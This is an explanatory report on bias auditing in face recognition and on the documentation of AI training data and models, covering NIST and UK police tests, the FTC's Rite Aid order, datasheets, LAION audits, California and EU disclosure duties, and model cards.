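### What a better score leaves open

The researchers had not given the companies their test set, but they had named the parliaments the portraits came from in their paper, so a company could have rebuilt the set and tuned its software to those faces. Official portraits are also an easy test because the subjects face the camera in good light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

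Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from identifying the person, which is what police and shops mostly want software to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that most performed differently across demographic groups. When algorithms decided whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. False matches were often most common for African American women.

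Fixing the training data can itself cause harm. IBM responded to the audit partly by building a large, varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use of their faces. *Saving Face* (Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) warns that well-meant audits can hurt the people they are supposed to protect.

Accuracy also does not settle whether anyone should use the software. A recognition system that never made a mistake would let police identify everyone at a demonstration. In June 2020, after mass protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Civil rights groups had cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns against police use, so the audit may have contributed to these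 companies' decisions, an effect that benchmarks cannot measure.

### False matches in recent tests

NIST still publishes comparisons of this kind. *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, compares false match rates by age, sex and region of birth. The test uses pairs of high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold, the similarity score above which two faces count as a match, so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. The rates still differ between groups. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similarity between the faces themselves, and they occur even when the pictures are perfect, so better cameras won't remove them.

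A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 can still produce many errors when police compare one face with a whole database. If that rate applied to each comparison, a search of 19 million pictures would return about 570 false matches.

### The UK police database

British police search a database of about that size, the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. Forces run about 25,000 face searches on it a month, usually with an image from a security camera or a phone. Biometric Update reports in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, although the company had updated it several times since.

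The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in December 2025. The laboratory used existing pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and mixed them with about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers from each of six groups. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had removed, so any match in the second set had to be wrong.

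With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold the software always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. The table gives the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one wrong person:

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
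| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white woman. Only 60 Black women took part, so the 9.9 percent figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, but chance can't explain a gap that large. People whose pictures are in the database are at risk, because a wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture.

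At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9 percent of searches, compared with 99.0 percent at 0.80. A different gap also appeared at 0.90, where the software found 97.9 percent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of white volunteers and 86.9 percent of Black volunteers. Police lose leads when the software misses a match, but a missed match doesn't put an innocent person on a list of suspects. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise in this test, with 97.4 percent of the right people found and false matches in 0.2 percent of searches. But the real database is about 100 times as large, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike.

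### What the police did about the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent, or by about 10,500 searches a month if forces ran 25,000. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later the council reversed the decision.

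If most of the lost leads were correct, this drop is much larger than the laboratory's figures would suggest. Police images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, so a high threshold may have discarded many correct matches. But some of the lost leads must have been the wrong people, and the published figures don't separate correct leads from wrong ones. As far as anyone outside can tell, the council chose between fairness and usefulness without knowing how much usefulness was at stake.

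The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99 percent "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, the rate was this high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

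The ministry's main defence is that trained staff look at every potential match and that officers must find other evidence before acting. It also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run without significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in early 2026. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

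Later evidence weakens the defence. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough other checks. This led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* report. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

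So the audit worked as far as the third of the five links, and the fourth held for about a month. Secrecy seems to have made the reversal easier. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Yet its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, wrote in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. Microsoft and IBM had to answer to customers and reporters within weeks of their results, whereas the police faced no outside pressure for over a year. The government has since promised an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

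### Rite Aid: a deployer that never tested

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of having shoplifted or caused other trouble. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable steps to protect customers. The company settled without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

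According to the FTC, the company did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask its two vendors whether they had. It filled its database with tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality, and did not track how often alerts were wrong. The software produced thousands of false matches, and some alerts flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Acting on the alerts, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The company could have found this pattern by recording which alerts turned out to be wrong.

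The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and requires it to delete the pictures it collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later returns to face recognition, or uses another system that identifies customers by their bodies or voices, it must:

- assess the risks in writing before use and at least once a year
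- test the system on the same schedule, under realistic conditions and with people who have agreed to take part
- measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination
- record whether each alert was wrong and what staff did about it
- check its database every month and remove any picture linked to two or more false alerts
- give the assessment to its board every year
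- stop using the system if it lacks good evidence of accuracy, or if it can't promptly fix a risk of serious harm

This comes close to continuous auditing and, unlike the UK police's arrangements, includes a duty to stop. The order also requires Rite Aid to tell customers when it acts on an alert and to investigate their complaints, which would help find errors that staff missed.

But the ban keeps these rules from applying to face recognition in Rite Aid's stores before 2029, so we can't yet tell from them whether such monitoring works. The company, which was already in bankruptcy, paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away one of the agency's best tools for getting money from companies. The ban protected future customers from false alerts, but those whom staff had already searched or thrown out got no money from the settlement.

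## Web-scale training data: what can be documented and what is disclosed

Buolamwini and Gebru could label all 1,270 faces in their benchmark by hand, but the training data of a general-purpose model, such as a text or image generator, is too large for that. Developers train these models on billions of web pages or captioned images, which they gather with software. Many start from Common Crawl, a free and growing archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit organisation. Anyone who wants to know which people the data represents has to rely on the developer's documents, or on an audit if the data is public.

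### From web page to product

The web itself over-represents some people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large set of English text that Google extracted from Common Crawl. In a sample of its pages, 51 percent were hosted in the United States. India has the world's second-largest English-speaking population but hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States.

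Filtering then made the skew worse. To exclude pornography and abuse, C4's creators dropped every page that contained a word from a banned list. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42 percent of the text in African American English, but only 6 percent in the English more typical of white Americans.

Image filters can have a similar effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) studied a common filter that keeps an image only if a model called CLIP rates it a good match for its caption. The filter was more likely to drop material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and some of the groups it cut most were already scarce in the unfiltered data.

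The evidence is mixed on whether models exaggerate the biases in the data used for pretraining, the main round of training. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a set of labelled photographs in which cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men. In the trained model's predictions, it was 68 percent more likely. Image generators seem to exaggerate in the same way, but *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that most of the apparent increase arose because captions in the training data often mention a person's sex, while users' prompts usually don't. Comparing similar captions and prompts shrank the gap between the data and the pictures considerably.

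After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task or improve its behavior. Fine-tuning can override the effects of pretraining. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that reducing bias in language models before fine-tuning them as text classifiers did little to reduce bias in the finished classifiers. The fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' bias better than bias in the pretrained models did.

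Fine-tuning can also hide bias. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which language models judged people from short texts in either African American English or standard American English. In an imaginary trial with no other evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and those of standard American English 62.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the figures may not hold for current models.

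Companies can also change what users see without retraining the model. In 2022 OpenAI adjusted its image generator, DALL·E 2, to produce more diverse pictures of people when the prompt didn't specify race or sex. Users worked out that the product was adding words to their prompts, which left the underlying model unchanged.

A document about training data mainly covers the first two of these steps, collection and filtering. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that developers can give extra weight to examples from under-represented groups during training. A model trained on skewed data can therefore still be fair, and a representative dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model.

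### What a datasheet asks

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018 and published the final version of *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet on its characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet has more than 50 questions in seven groups. An early version of the paper filled one in for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the mostly male and white benchmark that developers of face recognition relied on. The answers below are condensed:

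| Group of questions | What it asks | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist? | To study face recognition in uncontrolled photographs |
| Composition | What and whom does it contain? | 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white |
| Collection | Where did the data come from, and did people know? | News photographs from the web, picked out by a face detector; nobody told the people in them |
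| Preprocessing | What did the makers clean, crop or label? | They cropped and resized the faces and matched them to names from captions |
| Uses | What is it good for, and what should nobody do with it? | Comparing algorithms that decide whether two pictures show the same person |
| Distribution | Who can get it, and on what terms? | Anyone, from a University of Massachusetts website, since 2007 |
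| Maintenance | Who corrects mistakes? | The university's researchers, who list known errors online |

A developer who read the datasheet's answers on composition and collection would have learned that a high score on this benchmark was little evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned women. News photographs of the early 2000s mostly showed politicians, athletes and other celebrities, and 530 of the dataset's pictures are of George W. Bush. But the datasheet came a decade after the dataset. The website's warning about poorly represented groups dates from 2019, when companies had already been quoting their scores for years.

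One experiment has tested whether engineers act differently when they have a datasheet. For *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a machine learning problem and a dataset she had chosen for its ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The eleven who also got a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the twelve without one.

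The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and measured what engineers discussed rather than how their models affected people. The engineers may also have guessed the researcher's interests from the sheet's questions about consent and harm. Fewer engineers might read the sheet at a company, with a deadline and no observer.

Writing a good datasheet is also difficult. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions about their own data. Many couldn't see how the questions related to possible harms. Someone who doesn't see why a dataset's makeup matters will probably describe it only briefly.

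### Counting what is in LAION

With web-scale data, even a conscientious author may not know the answers. LAION, a German non-profit, built some of the largest public image datasets from Common Crawl. It collected links to images along with their alt text (the description a web page attaches to an image) and kept the pairs that CLIP rated as matching. LAION-400M (2021) has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B (2022) has nearly six billion. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

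Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited the first dataset within months, in *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (2021). They found that searches for ordinary words connected with women often returned pornography, and that the dataset contained racist slurs and images of rape.

A second audit asked whether a larger dataset would dilute such material. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the English part of the larger collection. The researchers ran the alt text through software that scores how hateful a text is, and defined the hate content rate as

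rate = captions scoring above a threshold / captions checked

The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in LAION-2B than in the smaller dataset. Since LAION-2B is also more than five times as large, it would hold about six times as many of them. Filtering on the images alone did not solve the problem, because an inoffensive picture can have a hateful caption. The scoring software makes mistakes, but it applied the same rule to both datasets, so the comparison is more reliable than either rate.

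Training on hateful captions does not necessarily produce a hateful model. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested 14 models, each trained on one of the two datasets, and measured how strongly they associated standard portraits of people with labels such as "criminal" or the names of apes. With more data, the models were less likely to confuse people with apes. But the larger models became 65 percent more likely to label a Black man a criminal and 69 percent more likely to label a Latino man one, while for the smaller models those probabilities fell by 20 and 47 percent. No datasheet could have predicted that the same change in data would have opposite effects depending on the size of the model.

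Researchers could do all this because LAION had published its data. Access to the data also allowed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to identify 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected were images of child sexual abuse, which he reported in December 2023. LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Other people had already downloaded the original, and models trained on it were in use around the world.

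### How documents get separated from data

Withdrawing a dataset rarely removes it from circulation. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people collected from the web, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, surveillance video of people walking across its campus. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the use of both datasets, and of Labeled Faces in the Wild, in nearly 1,000 papers. They found that both withdrawn datasets remained available as copies, as cleaned or relabelled versions, and through models already trained on them. They estimated that researchers used them hundreds of times after the withdrawal.

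A cleaned version of a dataset often has a new name and download page. Someone who finds it there may never see the notice that the original is no longer available, or the original's ban on commercial use. Users of a model trained on the data are even less likely to see either, since they don't handle the data.

Licences get lost in the same way. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, checked more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did show were wrong (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). A follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), traced nearly 4,000 datasets and found that their coverage of languages and countries, relative to the total, had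 not improved much since 2013. The lack of progress on coverage matters more for bias than the missing licences, and a large team had to piece together information that the datasets' own documents should have recorded.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, offers a template called a dataset card, which works like a short datasheet. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, counted 6,758 datasets in July 2022 and found that 72 percent had no card. In a sample of 321 cards, 18 percent described who had produced the source material and 12 percent who had labelled it.

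By March 2023, Hugging Face hosted 24,065 datasets, and 30.9 percent of them had a non-empty dataset card. But those datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024). The cards' content is more worrying, because the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets. These figures are out of date, since the number of datasets was then doubling every 18 weeks. The newer evidence concerns commercial developers, which two laws now require to publish some information about their data.

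### The Californian and European duties

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, copyright, licences, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and synthetic (software-generated) data. The duty extends beyond the big laboratories, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that substantially modify another developer's model to check whether it applies to them.

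Legislators passed the law partly because they expected disclosure to help reduce bias. The California Labor Federation backed the bill in part because employers might use AI to judge workers. But Shen and colleagues recount that, in response to industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact counts, and narrowed the scope from all AI to generative AI. The narrower scope excluded most systems that score or classify people, such as the health risk score and the face classifiers.

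The EU's AI Act has a similar duty for general-purpose models. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template is a six-page form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts:

- general information about the developer, the model and the types of data
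- a list of sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else
- how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Separate EU rules require representative data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

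The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, the notice recognises preventing discrimination as a legitimate reason for wanting the information the template covers. Open Future, which had proposed a more demanding template, complains that the official one accepts broad ranges for the size and makeup of datasets.

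### What the companies published

The California disclosures are mostly short and general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Google posted one brief statement for all its generative products, from advertising to YouTube. According to Shen and colleagues, Anthropic's disclosure is the most detailed of the three. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks its style suggests that Anthropic had a chatbot write it.

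In Europe, the prospect of fines evidently got developers to publish summaries of their training data, since most waited for the deadline. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March there was still nothing from OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with another 46 models that seem to need a summary and lack one.

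The lab grades each summary from A+ to F on two scales, using 242 separate checks. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. Some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
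| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have far less money than Google or OpenAI, so cost can't explain the poor grades. Disclosure is easier for them in one respect, though, because they build open models and have fewer commercial secrets to protect. The grades measure how well a document informs people, especially those with copyright or privacy claims, so a dataset with a severe skew could still earn an A+ if its developer described it well.

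The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no public summary named the websites the developer had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not which version. Some summaries were so hard to find that the lab came across them by accident. Google covered whole families of models with one document, which makes it difficult to tell what data any one model was trained on.

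### Whether an outsider could find bias this way

The California and European disclosures mostly don't show whom the training data represents. None of California's 12 topics covers this, and the European form covers types and sources of data rather than groups of people. A reader of OpenAI's California summary learns that the company used public data, but not how much of it came from India or how much African American English remained after filtering.

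Shen and colleagues conclude that checking whether data is representative takes either full access or a large enough random sample, and that existing policy doesn't require developers to provide either. A sample would be less of a burden than it sounds. If a share p of the documents comes from some group, then a random sample of n documents estimates that share with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

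A random sample of 10,000 documents can estimate the share of a group that makes up 5 percent of a dataset with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, however many billions of documents the dataset holds. An auditor would still need a reliable way to tell which group each document came from. A sample of that size is also unlikely to find very rare material. If Thiel had drawn 10,000 entries at random from LAION-5B, his chance of seeing at least one of the 3,226 he reported would have been about half a percent.

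Naming the version of Common Crawl would take even less work. Outsiders could use that and a description of the filters to repeat the counts that Dodge and colleagues made on C4, without seeing the developer's files. The version matters because the web changes. The Data Provenance Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that within about a year, site owners had placed more than 28 percent of C4's most actively maintained sources off limits to AI developers. A crawl that respects those limits will contain a different mix of writers from an older one.

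Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a summary is true. The idea of these summaries is partly based on nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues compare the two. In 1994, US regulators tested random samples of food and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later stopped random testing. Summaries are harder to check than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but nobody has a reliable way to determine what a dataset contained from the finished model.

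### Lawsuits and enforcement

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California shortly before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and forces it to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which US courts let governments regulate more freely than political speech. As AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* explains, he also found the trade-secret claim too general, since xAI had not identified any unique dataset or process that disclosure would destroy.

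xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, it had not published a decision ten days later. California told the court that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It also defended the law by stressing that it asks only for high-level descriptions. Those arguments pull against each other, because a description general enough to give nothing away to a rival gives little help to someone looking for bias. The ruling could affect other transparency laws as well, as Lawfare notes, so legislators who want more detailed disclosure have reason to watch it.

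Enforcement of California's AB 2013 looks weak. The law names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which Shen and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure might help copyright owners sue, so a developer could reasonably prefer to risk a small fine rather than disclose fully.

The EU has more power and can fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission contacted developers who had not published the form and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.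 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes other questions, about cybersecurity, outside testing and monitoring, but none about bias or the makeup of the data.

Copyright owners may benefit from these summaries because they have lawyers and a claim to pursue. People whom a skewed model treats worse would first have to show that the skew exists, which the summaries don't equip them to do. No published study appears to have measured whether a datasheet or either legal duty changed how a deployed model treats people.

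## Model cards: what they contain and whether they change anything

A model card shows buyers how often a finished model is wrong, and for whom, while a datasheet or training-data summary describes what went into it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that developers publish a one- or two-page card with every model they release, including test results for separate groups of people. Most of the team, which included Gebru and Raji, worked at Google.

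### The template field by field

The template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated it on a model that detects smiles in photographs. The table condenses their answers:

| Section | What the author should give | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and what type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
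| Intended use | What the model is for, who should use it, which uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that could affect accuracy, and which of them the author tested | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting could matter; tests covered only age and gender |
| Metrics | Which errors the author measured, at what threshold, with what uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
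| Evaluation data | The test data and why the author chose it | Celebrity photographs kept back from training, as a proof of concept |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Other photographs from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | The pictures show public figures, and nobody inferred anything new about them |
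| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

For anyone worried about bias, the quantitative analyses are the most useful part of a model card, provided they include combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, brought against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

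The smile detector's "smiling" labels were much more likely to be wrong for older men than for other people, but the detector wasn't necessarily worse at reading older men's faces. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of smiles and wrongly sees a smile on 10 percent of unsmiling faces in every group. If half the young women in the test pictures are smiling, 10 percent of their "smiling" labels will be wrong. If only 30 percent of the older men are smiling, 21 percent of theirs will be wrong. A model card that reports only one error rate could therefore suggest a bias that another rate wouldn't show, or miss a bias that another rate would reveal.

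A useful entry gives the size of each group and the margin of error as well as the error rate. On a card, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2017 results for Microsoft's face classifier would look like this (the group sizes and margins follow from their published percentages):

| Group | Test pictures | Misclassified | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | about 271 | 20.8% | ±4.8 points |
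| Darker-skinned men | about 318 | 6.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Lighter-skinned women | about 296 | 1.7% | ±1.5 points |
| Lighter-skinned men | about 385 | 0.0% | true rate probably below 1% |

An uninformative entry for the same product could truthfully give 93.7 percent accuracy on 1,270 portraits and add that the company takes fairness seriously. Real cards can be just as uninformative. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) quotes a company whose ethics section said only that it had "attempted to avoid bias and other ethical risks by not including demographic data". This gives a buyer no information about error rates, and the model may still have relied on proxies for that data.

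Mitchell and colleagues' second example was a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. Users had already noticed the fault, so the card recorded a repair. The team thought writing cards routinely might help developers find such faults earlier. They warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and also recommended outside audits.

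### What authors leave out

The largest counts of what cards contain are now history, since they date from before the release of ChatGPT. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

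| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A card's limitations section did not necessarily cover bias. About 30 percent of these sections covered problems with the data, or one in twenty cards overall. Evaluation sections tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, and figures like this had hidden the performance gaps in face analysis.

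Bhat and colleagues read 132 model documents by hand in the same year. About 35 percent discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10 percent gave a measurement or explained what the developers had done about a problem. Hugging Face was already promoting model cards and offering lessons on how to write them, yet only one of the 50 cards sampled from the site discussed bias or ethics.

More recent cards mention bias more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) reports that about 60 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned it, though often superficially, while more than 90 percent described the model's architecture and computing needs. The rise from 35 percent may not mean that card writers have improved, since the two teams chose their cards differently. Mamirov and colleagues also counted 947 different section headings, 97 of them for information about how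 to use a model, so even a diligent buyer would struggle to compare two cards.

Model cards still very rarely report results for combinations of groups. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 long cards from among the most popular models on Hugging Face, so these should be some of the best cards. The entry for combined-group results was empty in 44 of them.

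### Two attempts to improve cards

Liang and colleagues tested whether a better card affects a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers measured the change in weekly downloads from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after, and compared it with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

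Downloads rose 2.2 percent for the first batch of 26 models and 2.4 percent for its comparison group, so the new cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose 29 percent, with a confidence interval from 11 to 48 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but they posted the second batch of cards only a week later, so its three weeks of follow-up also included the holiday. With so few models, a sudden jump in downloads for a couple of them could explain the difference between the batches.

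The other attempt was DocML, a tool that Bhat and colleagues built into the software data scientists use to write code. It displays the template's sections beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns users about empty ones before they export the card. Sixteen people each worked on a flawed card, eight of them with the tool. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as that the model used race as an input, and none of the other eight did. If the tool had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five.

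Each card also contained three planted errors. People with the tool corrected 9 of their 24, and people without it corrected 10. Prompting authors to fill gaps therefore didn't make the existing text more accurate, at least in an hour-long session with an unfamiliar tool.

Neither the number of times a model is downloaded nor the completeness of its card measures harm. An honest card for a biased model ought to reduce downloads among people who would have used it badly. A developer can fill in every section of a card for a model that fails one group and sell the model anyway. To learn whether cards reduce harm, researchers would have to follow the organisations that read them and count the errors in their models' decisions about people.

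### Bias results from the largest developers

Leading AI companies now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and cover a model and its safeguards. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Companies have since added many such tests, and demographic bias takes up a small part of a system card.

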